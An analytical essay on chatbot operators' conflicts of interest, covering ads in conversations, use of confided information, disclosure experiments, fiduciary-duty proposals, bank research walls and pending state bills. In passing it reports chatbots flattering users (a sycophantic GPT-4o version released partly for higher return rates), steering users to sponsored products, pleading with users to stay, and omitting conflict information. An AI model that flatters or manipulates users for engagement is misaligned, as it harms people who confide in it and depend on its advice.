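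OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, describes a test of "Sponsored Agents," which let users who click an ad chat with a business's agent. Businesses can then sell to users in the same app where those users confide in ChatGPT. Under Standard 3.05, that could be acceptable for someone booking a hotel, since the user chose to click and nobody is obviously exploiting him. It would be harder to defend if the agent began the conversation by bringing up what he had told ChatGPT about his divorce.

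### Using what people confide

A professional can keep a secret and still profit from it. Catholic canon law distinguishes disclosure from use unusually clearly. It forbids a priest to reveal what he hears in confession, and separately forbids him to use it to the penitent's detriment, even when there is no danger of revealing it. Similarly, a broker who knows that a customer is about to place a large order may not trade ahead of it for his own profit. Therapists' codes focus more on disclosure than on use, but a therapist who used a client's confidences to sell him something could violate the ban on exploitation.

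OpenAI promises to keep users' chats confidential, and advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, never the chats. But OpenAI doesn't promise not to use the chats itself, and its ad system does use them. If a user turns personalization off, the system stops using other conversations but still uses the current one.

Advertisers might still learn something when a user clicks an ad. If a company asks OpenAI to show its ad in conversations about divorce, it can guess that people who click the ad were discussing divorce. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) mentions safeguards against narrow targeting, which would make such guesses less reliable. A click also reveals much less than handing over users' data, which the Federal Trade Commission accused the therapy app BetterHelp of doing.

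Erickson proposes that a chatbot acting as a fiduciary should not share, sell or otherwise exploit confided information in ways that harm the user. Like the rule for confessors, this proposal allows harmless uses. An ad for a meal kit below a recipe probably harms nobody. An ad for a dating app, chosen because the user said last month that she felt unloved, uses a confidence she gave for another purpose, though harm may be difficult to prove. A simpler rule would forbid operators to choose ads based on personal conversations, as Utah does for mental health chatbots. Users would lose some useful ads, but regulators would not have to prove that each ad caused harm.

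### Figueroa's case for keeping promotion out of companionship

Figueroa argues for a ban on undisclosed promotion in conversations that users understand as companionship. Figueroa relies on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that each social setting has its own norms about what information may pass between people and for what purpose. Someone who tells a companion chatbot that she feels ugly expects comfort. If the reply recommends a face cream in the same caring tone, she can no longer tell comfort from selling, even if everything it says about the cream is true. On this view, the promotion harms the whole relationship as well as her finances, because it gives her reason to doubt later kind remarks.

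Consumer law already contains much of what the proposal needs. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding a message's commercial purpose as misleading if this is likely to lead the average consumer to buy something she otherwise wouldn't. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can make rules against unfair or deceptive practices. Figueroa prefers consumer law to the EU's AI Act, whose transparency duties require an operator to disclose that the user is talking to a machine but don't cover advertising inside the conversation.

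Figueroa concedes that companion chatbots have not yet fully built such advertising into their business, but offers the proposal as a precaution, arguing that a profitable practice is harder to remove once companies depend on it. That seems reasonable given how quickly ChatGPT's advertising has grown. By October 2026 it had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

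The scope of the ban is less clear. Figueroa mostly objects to undisclosed promotion, but the statutory amendment at the end of the article would keep all advertising, disclosed or not, out of the dialogue and the chatbot's persona. The wider ban is better. Boine could see that Replika was asking her to subscribe, so a ban on hidden promotion might not have covered the article's main example. The wider ban also avoids having to decide whether a label is enough when the user trusts the chatbot doing the advertising.

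### Advertising as the price of free access

The best argument for advertising is that it lets people use a good chatbot without paying. OpenAI credits ads with helping to keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. Someone who can't afford a therapist probably can't easily afford a subscription either, and a ban on ads could leave them with a worse chatbot or none. Britain banned most commissions on investment advice at the end of 2012, and critics have blamed the ban for leaving people with small savings unable to afford an adviser.

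So far, though, advertising has paid for only a little of this access. A billion dollars a year spread over more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar each, although not all of them see ads and the sum will probably grow. OpenAI also offers free use without ads, but with fewer messages and without features such as image generation. Users who have that option need to accept ads only to get the extra messages and features.

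Wu and colleagues doubt the access argument for another reason. They argue that a chatbot that steers users toward expensive products is worth less to those users than one without ads. Their experiments support this for sponsored recommendations, but not for labeled ads below an independent answer. The access argument can justify such labeled ads without justifying promotion inside the reply.

But promotion inside the reply may be worth far more to advertisers than promotion outside it. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, placing sponsored books first in the chatbot's list barely changed what people chose, but having the chatbot argue for them nearly tripled sponsored choices compared with the search page. An operator short of money therefore has a strong reason to let ads into the answers, and a promise in a blog post does little to prevent it. A legal ban on paid promotion inside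 replies would take no revenue from an operator that already keeps that promise. It would also cost companion apps little at present, because they earn most of their revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases.

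## Disclosure and consent as a remedy

An investment adviser may recommend a company in which he owns shares if he tells the client and she agrees, but a therapist may not have sex with a client even if the client consents. A chatbot operator would prefer the adviser's rule, because it could then keep its engagement target and add a notice. Whether it should have that option depends on what users would need to understand before they could consent, and on how people behave when an adviser discloses a conflict.

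### Conflicts a client can accept

Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), an adviser with an interest that might bias his advice, even unconsciously, can eliminate the conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Consent excuses the conflict, but the advice must still serve the client's best interest. Even if a client accepts that her adviser earns a commission, he may not recommend a fund that is bad for her.

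Even a sophisticated client can't waive the whole fiduciary duty or accept every conflict at once. The SEC cites a standard summary of agency law, which reasons that people can weigh the definite risk of a particular deal but can't foresee how the other party will exploit a sweeping release. The commission applies the same rules to "robo-advisers" (automated investment services), so the law already recognizes informed consent to the conflicts of a company that advises through software.

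*Regulation best interest*, a federal rule in the eCFR, requires brokers to disclose conflicts in writing, at or before the time of a recommendation, and to take reasonable care that the recommendation suits the customer. Firms must also have policies for handling conflicts and for complying with the rest of the rule. The rule doesn't require the customer's consent, and its limits on incentives apply mainly to individual brokers, so a firm can keep many of its own conflicts if it discloses them. If this rule were applied word for word to AI assistants, the duty of care would still apply, but the rule would do little about an engagement target, because the interest belongs to the company and there is no individual broker to restrain.

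Therapists can rely on consent much less. Standard 3.06 of the psychologists' code, the general rule on conflicts of interest, has no exception for clients who agree. Standard 10.05 bans sexual intimacy with current clients, and the ban lasts for at least two years after therapy ends. After that, the psychologist still has to show that there was no exploitation. The Wisconsin Legislature made sexual contact with a current client a felony and wrote into the statute that "Consent is not an issue." The law also covers clergy and unlicensed people who perform psychotherapy or claim to.

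One reason for such a rule is that a client's consent may result from the same relationship that makes her vulnerable. An engagement target is far less serious than sexual exploitation, but the same doubt about consent arises when an operator asks someone who already depends on its companion chatbot to accept the target.

### What valid consent requires

The SEC requires disclosure specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. Writing that an adviser "may" have a conflict does not count as disclosure if the conflict already exists. The commission ruled against the Robare Group, which had told clients it might receive a certain type of compensation when it already had an arrangement to receive it.

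An adviser doesn't have to check that each client understood a conflict, and he can sometimes infer consent from a client's decision to stay. But he can't rely on that consent if he knew, or should have known, that the client didn't understand what the conflict meant. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to an ordinary investor, he has to eliminate or reduce it until he can explain it.

Therapists must obtain consent to the treatment itself. They have to tell clients, as early as they can, about its likely course, the fees, any third parties involved and the limits of confidentiality, and give them a chance to ask questions. When the law treats a client as unable to consent, as it often does with children, the therapist normally needs permission from someone who can consent for them. An operator with teenage users would also have to deal with users who can't legally consent for themselves.

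Continued use of an engagement-optimized chatbot shouldn't count as consent to the optimization. The chatbot is designed to make people return, so a user may come back whether or not she has accepted that goal.

### Experiments with disclosed conflicts

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advice. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. Some of the 147 student participants guessed the value of coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others examined the jars closely and advised them. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more the further it exceeded the true value. A note in large bold type under the advice disclosed this conflict in one of the two groups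 that had it.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the amount advisers suggested by $4. Guessers discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more than when the conflict was hidden, so their guesses rose too. Their errors grew significantly, while the fall in their earnings was just short of statistical significance.

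The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the average guess in the last column was almost exactly right, although individual guesses missed by more. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes corrected their mistakes. Cain and the same colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those who had to disclose the conflict in their own handwriting $255,394. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, but the effects on earnings were similar to those in the coin experiment.

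*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may expect the listener to discount their advice, and exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel that exaggerating is more acceptable once the listener has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

The same thing can happen with a chatbot, even if it feels nothing. An operator might add a disclosure notice and find that fewer users return. If the operator keeps choosing versions of the chatbot by their return rate, it will tend to select one that wins those users back despite the notice, even if nobody at the company intends this.

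Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Telling some of them that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down made no significant difference.

### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

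Disclosure can also make people follow advice that they trust less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and had half of them advise the other half on which of two dice to roll for prizes. In a pilot test, 98% of people had preferred the prizes for die A. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the other person chose die B. Of the people they advised, 42% chose B when the adviser did not disclose this incentive, and 76% did when the adviser disclosed it.

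The people being advised had full information about the prizes and chose in front of the adviser. Those who knew that the adviser would get a prize if they chose B trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser because the disclosure had become a request for a favor.

Disclosing a conflict of interest made people more likely to follow advice in an experiment on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut, which Sah (2023) recounts in *The paradox of disclosure*. A man offered more than 250 passengers either $5 or a lottery worth less than $5 on average. Only 8% took the lottery when he made no recommendation, compared with 20% when he recommended it and 42% when he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it. Passengers said they hadn't wanted to imply that he was biased. In Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *Insinuation Anxiety*, this worry persisted whether the conflict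 was large or small and whether or not the law required the disclosure.

Disclosure can even increase trust. Sah and colleagues studied more than 250 recorded consultations in which men learned that they had early prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation have similar survival rates. Among patients whose surgeons admitted to a bias toward surgery, 71% had surgery, compared with 26% of the other surgeons' patients. Surgeons who made the admission may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also randomly assigned about 450 men to watch a video of an actor playing a surgeon, either with or without the admission. Surgery was chosen by 74% of the men who heard the admission and 65% of those who didn't, a much smaller difference than in the recorded consultations. The men had taken "I'm a surgeon" as evidence of expertise.

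### When disclosure helps

People are much less likely to follow biased advice when a third party, rather than the adviser, discloses the conflict. In another of the dice experiments, 84% followed the advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict and 52% when a third party did, according to Sah. People trusted the advice about equally little in both cases, so the third party's disclosure warned them without pressuring them to follow it. Letting people change their choice privately, after the adviser had left, also reduced the share who followed the advice, from 88% to 50%.

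Giving people time to think about a disclosure can reduce the false impression of expertise it can create. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that a blogger's disclosure could make readers trust her expertise more, but less so when they deliberated about what she had disclosed.

Some laboratory studies have found that disclosure protects people. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these studies made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. A doctor who sincerely believes in the drug she is paid to promote gives patients no such clue. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy conclude from a coin-jar experiment that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse even when advisers have reputations to consider. They add that disclosure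 may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns human advisers, often strangers, with small prizes at stake. Notices in chatbots also have limits. In the book-buying experiment, labels and a warning helped people spot the promotion but didn't significantly reduce how often they chose sponsored books. Reminders to take a break, such as OpenAI's, and legally required notices that a chatbot is not human don't disclose the operator's interest.

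### A notice about an engagement target

Consider again the operator that tested two versions of its chatbot and released the one with the higher return rate. It could truthfully write:

> We make more money when people keep coming back. We chose this version of the chatbot partly because 52% of its test users came back the next week, compared with 49% for another version. We have not checked which version left people better off, or whether this one is slower to suggest a doctor, a counselor or a friend. You can switch to the other version in Settings. It costs the same and will remember your conversations.

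This wording is much better than "we may use engagement data to improve your experience," which would fail the SEC's test if an adviser wrote something similar. But it still doesn't tell users how the conflict affects the advice, because the operator hasn't found out. To find out, the operator would have to study what the chatbot tells people in distress. If it found that they were getting worse advice, it should fix the chatbot rather than add a sentence to the notice.

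According to Cain, disclosure works only if the listener can estimate how far the conflict has influenced the advice and correct for it, and if the disclosure itself does no harm. Suppose the woman who talks about her marriage every night asks whether to see a couples counselor, and the chatbot suggests that she wait. The notice gives her a reason to doubt this reply but no way to judge how much to doubt it. Someone guessing the value of a jar of coins can take a few dollars off an adviser's estimate, but she has no obvious way to discount a suggestion to wait.

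The notice lets a user switch versions and ask again because otherwise she could refuse only by giving up the chatbot she confides in. But at one in the morning, in the middle of an argument with her husband, she probably won't open a settings page. If she does read the notice, she may mainly learn that the chatbot's company makes money from her visits, at a time when she has nobody else to talk to.

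An operator could show a notice about its engagement target before a user in distress signs up and email it to her again later, when she can decide outside the conversation. That would help, but she would still find it harder to act on the notice than someone who asks for recipes, and she has more need to. Under the SEC's approach, advisers should eliminate or reduce a conflict that the client can't realistically evaluate, and an engagement target is such a conflict for users in distress.

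### Should the chatbot announce its own conflicts?

Erickson proposes that a chatbot disclose its own conflicts of interest, for instance at the top of a message, when a reasonable person would consider it compromised by its ownership, financial interests or political incentives. A chatbot whose operator had taken money from payday lenders would mention this when a user asked about small-business loans, and Grok might remind users who ask about Elon Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral. If a conflict was harmful enough, the chatbot could decline to answer and explain why.

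Disclosure works well for the loan because the user learns about a specific interest when it matters and can look elsewhere. But an engagement target affects every conversation, and users would soon stop reading a warning at the top of every message. The model also can't report how its operator selected it unless the operator supplies that information, and even then the model may not pass it on, as the flight-booking experiments showed.

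The dice experiments raise another problem. A companion that tells a lonely user "my company earns more if you stay" is disclosing a conflict, but the sentence also works as a plea to stay. People may not feel as awkward about disappointing software as about disappointing a person, although some participants were polite even to the chatbot that wrote that it was grabbing their arm. It would be safer to put the notice outside the conversation, in the operator's name, and to have a regulator publish the same facts.

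Erickson responds to the worry that such notices would undermine trust by asking whether openness might strengthen it in the long run. It might, but more trust isn't always a good result, since the surgeons' admission of bias made their biased recommendation more persuasive to patients.

### Cost, choice and the courts

Disclosure is inexpensive and leaves the decision with the user. A widower who enjoys three hours with a companion app every evening may read the notice, understand it and carry on. A ban on engagement targets would remove that choice, though it is hard to see what he would lose if the operator chose the app's next version by a measure other than engagement.

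Publishing the information may do more good than showing it to users, even though few people look for it. Sah cites a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a public website of drug-company payments. But the SEC expects some advisers to give up a conflict rather than disclose it and risk losing the client, and an operator might likewise drop a retention target that it would be embarrassed to see in a newspaper. Or the operator might only rename the target. Cain warns that people will go to some expense to avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure rule. An operator could stop recording return visits as a target but still choose versions of its assistant by a measure that closely tracks them.

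Disclosure rules also tend to survive constitutional challenges in the United States better than restrictions on speech do. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about the terms of a service, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. But in 2018 the court ruled that notices California had required from pregnancy centers were probably unconstitutional. A notice that gives two return rates has a good chance of counting as factual. An operator could much more easily challenge a mandatory warning that an app is "designed to be addictive."

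## Binding a company instead of a person

A psychologist who exploits a client can lose her license, and she can consider that risk when she decides what to tell him. No one at a chatbot company is in her position. Several teams at OpenAI worked on the flattering version of GPT-4o, and one of them objected to it, so a licensing board would have struggled to decide whose license to revoke.

Legislators could put the duty on the company instead, as they have in finance. But critics doubt that a company can serve its shareholders and also be loyal to its users.

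### Information fiduciaries

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Jack Balkin (2015), a law professor at Yale. He argued that many online services resemble doctors and lawyers in that they encourage people to trust them with information but keep their operations secret, so users can't tell what the company will do with what it learns. Balkin calls such companies information fiduciaries, a term that covers any person or business that has taken on "special duties with respect to the information they obtain" through a relationship (quoted in Haupt 2020, *Platforms as Trustees*). The legal scholar Daniel Solove, writing for TeachPrivacy, traces the idea to a 2001 article by Ian Kerr and wants the law to apply it to AI companies, especially when people use AI for healthcare or therapy.

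Balkin's fiduciaries would owe duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, though perhaps narrower ones than a doctor owes. A company that shared users' information with a partner would also have to ensure that the partner was legally bound by the same duties, according to the abstract of Balkin's 2020 essay, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries* (2020).

Most of this concerns data, but the worry about engagement targets is about advice. An operator could keep everything the woman says about her marriage confidential and still release whichever chatbot kept her talking. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog's proposal in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) fits chatbots better because it would also forbid companies from designing digital tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

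### The divided-loyalty objection

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that a company like Facebook could be loyal to its users, because its directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If Facebook put users first, it would make the site less addictive and earn less, so its directors might have to breach their duty to shareholders to honor the duty to users.

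Khan and Pozen considered several ways to reconcile a duty to users with directors' duties to shareholders, and found none satisfactory. Facebook could put users first, but they thought the corporate law of Delaware, which governs Facebook's directors, did not allow that. Loyalty to users might pay off in the long run, but then Facebook would presumably have tried it already. Legislators could rewrite corporate law, but Balkin had not proposed that. Or the duty to users could give way whenever it seriously threatened the company's value, but then it is hard to see what would make it fiduciary.

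They also feared that a weak duty would make legislators complacent about the companies' market power. Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, has examined the case for breaking up the largest platforms, much as Congress separated commercial banks from investment banks in the 1930s.

Part of this critique is weaker for a chatbot than for Facebook. Khan and Pozen point out in *Symposium*, a summary of their article, that doctors give individual judgments and need sensitive information to do so, while Facebook supplies a communications network and demands personal data as a condition of use. A chatbot that answers a question about a marriage does give an individual judgment, and it needs private information to give a good one. Many chatbot users also pay for the service, whereas Facebook's only paying customers are advertisers. The comparison with a doctor therefore fits a chatbot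 better than it fit Facebook. But the conflict over return visits is much the same, since shareholders gain from them whether the money comes from ads or renewals.

### Who owes loyalty to whom

Balkin replied in 2020 that the proposal is fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders but would still transform business models. Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* explains how both can be true. Corporate law places the duty to shareholders on directors, while Balkin would place the duty to users on the company, so neither would owe loyalty to both groups. Directors must also pursue profit within the law. Delaware's courts treat a director who knowingly makes the company break the law as disloyal to the company, even if the violation is profitable. On this view, a director who approved a less engaging chatbot because a statute required it would not wrong shareholders,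 just as a director who paid for a legally required smoke filter would not.

Shareholders rarely win such cases even when no statute is involved, because courts presume that directors acted in good faith for the company. Tuch cites scholars who know of only one decision outside corporate takeovers in which a court faulted directors for failing to maximize shareholder value, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). Henry Ford had testified that his company existed to do good for everybody and made money "incidentally." Tuch also points to Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, Delaware corporations that have their own shareholders and act as fiduciaries for clients. Their example suggests that divided loyalty doesn't make a duty to users impossible.

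This answers the legal objection, but only for duties that the law imposes. A promise of loyalty in an operator's published principles isn't a law that its directors must obey. By Tuch's own account, directors may then favor users only to benefit shareholders in the long term, even if courts seldom check. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose, but users can't sue to enforce that duty.

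It also does not help much that shareholders may suffer from a company's harms in other ways. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta stockholder argued that directors should consider investors' wider portfolios, which can lose value when one company damages the rest of the economy. Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected the argument, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that company.

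The practical half of Khan and Pozen's objection still holds. A company that loses money by being loyal has a strong incentive to read the duty as narrowly as it can. Tuch answers that the law often imposes fiduciary duties because of this kind of self-interest, and that strict duties might cut off some sources of income, which wouldn't count against them. That seems right, but it makes the wording of the duty very important, and Tuch agrees that the proposal needs to be more specific about how far the duties reach.

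### Eliminate, neutralize or cease

Lange explains that fiduciary law ranks the ways of dealing with a conflict of interest. A fiduciary who can eliminate the conflict must do so. One who can't must neutralize it, which means keeping it from shaping his judgment. If he can do neither, he must stop the conflicted activity.

An operator that sells subscriptions can't eliminate its interest in renewals unless it gives the chatbot away. Lange therefore proposes four measures to neutralize the interest:

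- **Separate teams.** The people accountable for engagement would not control training, evaluation or the rules for when the chatbot steps in to help a troubled user.
- **Independent review.** Reviewers would judge training and evaluation by users' interests, and the operator would have to justify in writing any choice that put engagement first.
- **Audit trails.** The operator would record why it made each decision that affects users, so that an outsider or a regulator could check it later.
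- **Named responsibility.** Someone identifiable would answer for each of these decisions.

If OpenAI had had all four in April 2025, the staff who decided whether to release HH, the flattering version, would not have known that it brought people back more often. A reviewer might well have asked why the company had no test for sycophancy. Records would now show whether return visits influenced the release, which outsiders have had to piece together from interviews, and one named person would have been responsible for the decision. But users in the A/B test also liked HH, so OpenAI might still have released it.

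These measures work only if engineers can separate engagement from what the model learns to aim for, and Lange says current methods struggle to do that. If nobody can, the third rule applies and the operator must stop the conflicted activity.

Lange does not specify whether that activity is the engagement target or the whole chatbot. The target is the more sensible reading, because an operator that stops training and selecting its chatbot for return visits has ended the activity that creates the conflict and can keep running the service. This is technically feasible, since Meta's engineers deliberately built their engagement reward models as separate components and could have left them out.

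An operator can't as easily remove the sycophancy that comes from training on human ratings. Lange's doubt is well founded there, but at a company that never measures retention, the problem is a bias in the training data, which separating teams would not correct.

### The wall between analysts and bankers

Banks have tried separation before. During the stock boom of the late 1990s, analysts at investment banks published research on companies that their bankers wanted as clients, and it was often far too flattering. Ten firms settled with US regulators in 2003, agreeing to pay $487.5 million in penalties, give up $387.5 million in gains, and spend $432.5 million on independent research and $80 million on investor education (SEC, *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions*, 2003).

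They also agreed to reorganize. The table's left column summarizes terms from the Alabama Securities Commission's *Addendum A* (2003), a copy of the undertakings, and the right column adapts them to a chatbot operator.

| Rule for the banks | Possible rule for a chatbot operator |
|---|---|
| Analysts and bankers have separate offices and reporting lines | Staff who train and release models do not report to the growth team |
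| Bankers have no say in analysts' budgets, pay or evaluations | The growth team has no say in model staff's budgets, pay or evaluations |
| A significant part of a lead analyst's pay depends on the measured quality and accuracy of the research | A significant part of model staff's pay depends on how users fare |
| Bankers may ask for analysts' views only through research managers or with legal or compliance staff present | Retention figures reach model staff only through a compliance officer |
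| A committee without bankers reviews changes in ratings | A committee without growth staff reviews each release |
| Employees must report any attempt to influence research for the sake of banking business | Employees must report pressure to release a version because it brings people back |
| The firm publishes its analysts' ratings and price targets every quarter | The operator publishes follow-up studies of its users |

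The rules on reporting lines and committees carry over fairly easily. The rule on pay is harder to adapt because a stock's price eventually shows whether an analyst was right, and nothing comparable shows whether a chatbot gave good advice about a marriage. To find out, an operator would have to follow users for months and ask them how the advice worked out.

The banks' rules also let analysts' pay depend on the results of the whole firm, which at a large bank ties it only weakly to any one deal. At a company whose main product is a chatbot, those results depend heavily on how many people keep using it, so employees benefit from continued use if their pay depends on the results or they own shares. A wall at such a company would need stricter pay rules than the banks had, and those rules might make it hard to recruit.

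A research report and a share offering are separate products made by separate people, whereas a chatbot's reply both gives advice and brings the user back. An operator can still let the growth team control price, speed and the look of the app, but give it no say in what the chatbot tells users.

One term of the settlement, largely overlooked in this debate, might suit chatbots. The banks had to offer customers free research from independent firms on some companies. A chatbot operator could likewise pay for a second opinion, from a counselor or another organization's model, when a user asks a question on which the operator's interest may differ from the user's. The woman could then compare two answers about couples counseling, one from a source with nothing to gain from her return.

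The wall seems to have partly worked. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became less frequent and more informative after the settlement and related rules. An earlier version, by Wang, Kadan and others, concluded that the rules had partially achieved their goal. A later study found that recommendations had improved for institutional investors but not for retail investors, according to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*. That result is discouraging for chatbots, whose users have more in common with retail investors than with institutions.

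Regulators could enforce these terms through court judgments. In December 2025, the SEC agreed to end the remaining terms, subject to the court's approval, because FINRA had since adopted an industry-wide rule on the same conflicts (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025).

### The attorneys general's letter

Four days later, on December 9, 42 state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) asked 13 AI companies for something similar. One of the 16 requests in their letter was to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety." The companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Replika and Character.AI's developer, had until January 16 to commit to the changes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). California, where 11 of the 13 companies have their addresses, did not sign, though its attorney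 general had already written to OpenAI's board.

Most of Lange's measures have counterparts in the letter. The attorneys general asked the companies to make named executives responsible for sycophancy, to tie employees' performance reviews to safety as well as growth, and to submit to independent audits that regulators could review. They also wanted outside researchers to test models before release and publish the results without the companies' approval. They asked for less record-keeping than Lange does. The companies would log incidents and the changes they made in response, but not the reasons for every decision that affects users.

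The request for separation is only one sentence long, and it could mean anything from putting two teams in different buildings to leaving the head of sales out of one meeting. It also covers only decisions about "model safety," which is narrower than Lange's category of decisions that affect users. A chatbot that gently discourages someone from couples counseling might never be considered a safety problem, so the growth team could keep tuning that kind of reply.

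The same sentence had appeared a month earlier in a list of proposals by three former federal officials, which Georgetown Law (2025) published. They added questions to test whether a company really separates safety from revenue decisions. How often in the past year did a safety review override a plan to make money? When did the company last lower a revenue goal to make a model safer? An operator that shows the separation on its organization chart but can't answer either question probably doesn't maintain it in practice.

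Joint letters like this one have no legal force, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*, but they put a warning on record that a state can use in a later lawsuit. The banks agreed to their walls in settlements that a court could enforce.

### Whether such rules change what customers get

The best evidence comes from annuities, contracts that people buy from insurers for retirement income. Brokers sell many of them on commission. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang studied variable annuities, whose value depends on how their underlying investments perform. Insurers typically paid brokers more for selling worse annuities, and sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

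In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they dealt with retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense variable annuities then fell by 52%. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, before all of it had taken effect, so much of the change came from firms preparing for it. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude every other cause, but the drop was so large that it's hard to believe the rule had no effect.

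In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi compared annuity sales on either side of borders between states whose courts treat brokers as fiduciaries and states whose courts do not. Fiduciary duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point, or roughly $250 a year on $100,000. The researchers attributed this mainly to better advice rather than to compliance costs, which may have driven weaker firms out of business.

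Britain went further in 2012 and tried to eliminate the conflict by banning most commissions. A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the country's financial regulator found that sales of products that used to pay high commissions had fallen, while sales of those that had paid little or nothing had risen. The ban may also have reduced access to advice. By 2014–15 customers were buying about two-thirds of retail investment products without advice, up from about 40% three years earlier, although some banks had other reasons to stop advising people with small savings.

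All three cases suggest that rules about conflicts can change what firms sell. But those rules covered products with published fees and known commissions, so regulators, competitors and researchers could see which ones were bad for customers. A chatbot's advice has no comparable figures, so an operator could comply formally and change very little. The finance evidence therefore supports banning something a regulator can observe, such as the use of a retention target in release decisions, better than it supports a general duty of loyalty.

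### Advisers who believe their own advice

Conflict-of-interest rules don't protect a customer whose adviser sincerely believes in bad advice. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, examined the accounts of more than 4,000 Canadian advisers and their clients. The advisers traded too much, chased past returns and favored expensive, actively managed funds, even with their own money. Many continued to do so after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress.

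These advisers would probably have recommended the same expensive funds to their own mothers. Commissions had not corrupted their judgment, at least not in any way they could notice, so the advisers needed better training, and disclosing or even abolishing the commissions would probably not have improved their advice much.

A chatbot trained on users' ratings can go wrong in the same way, and the attorneys general acknowledge that it can become more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer." An operator could completely separate its teams, tie nobody's pay to growth, and still release a sycophantic chatbot. As with other failures of care, the remedy is to test and retrain the chatbot rather than to separate teams.

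But someone else can still profit from an honest mistake. A fund company can hire an adviser who already believes in expensive funds and promote him when he sells a lot of them, without ever bribing him. An operator does much the same when it chooses among versions of a chatbot by how often users return, and the chosen model happens to flatter people. Every engineer involved may be sincere, in which case nobody could be disciplined under a professional code that applies only to guilty individuals. A rule that forbade the company to choose its models by how often users return would still apply.

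## Statutes that apply such duties to chatbots

No US state appears to have enacted a rule that directly forbids companies from choosing their chatbots based on how often users return. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Most of the laws that have passed restrict what a chatbot may tell a child, and few mention the operator's interest in keeping people talking.

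### North Carolina's duty of loyalty

The closest match to a professional conflict-of-interest rule is a North Carolina bill that has not become law. State senator Jim Burgin introduced the first version, S 624, in March 2025. That version already contained a duty of loyalty covering emotional dependence, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025). A second version, S 963, went to the state Senate's rules committee in May 2026.

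S 963, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), would bar operators from designing chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests." Anyone who gives the operator personal information is a trusting party, so a user would not have to prove that the operator undertook to act in the user's interests, which is the hardest part of a fiduciary claim. The bill defines best interests as those affected when a user entrusts "data, labor, or attention" to the operator, and engagement targets measure attention.

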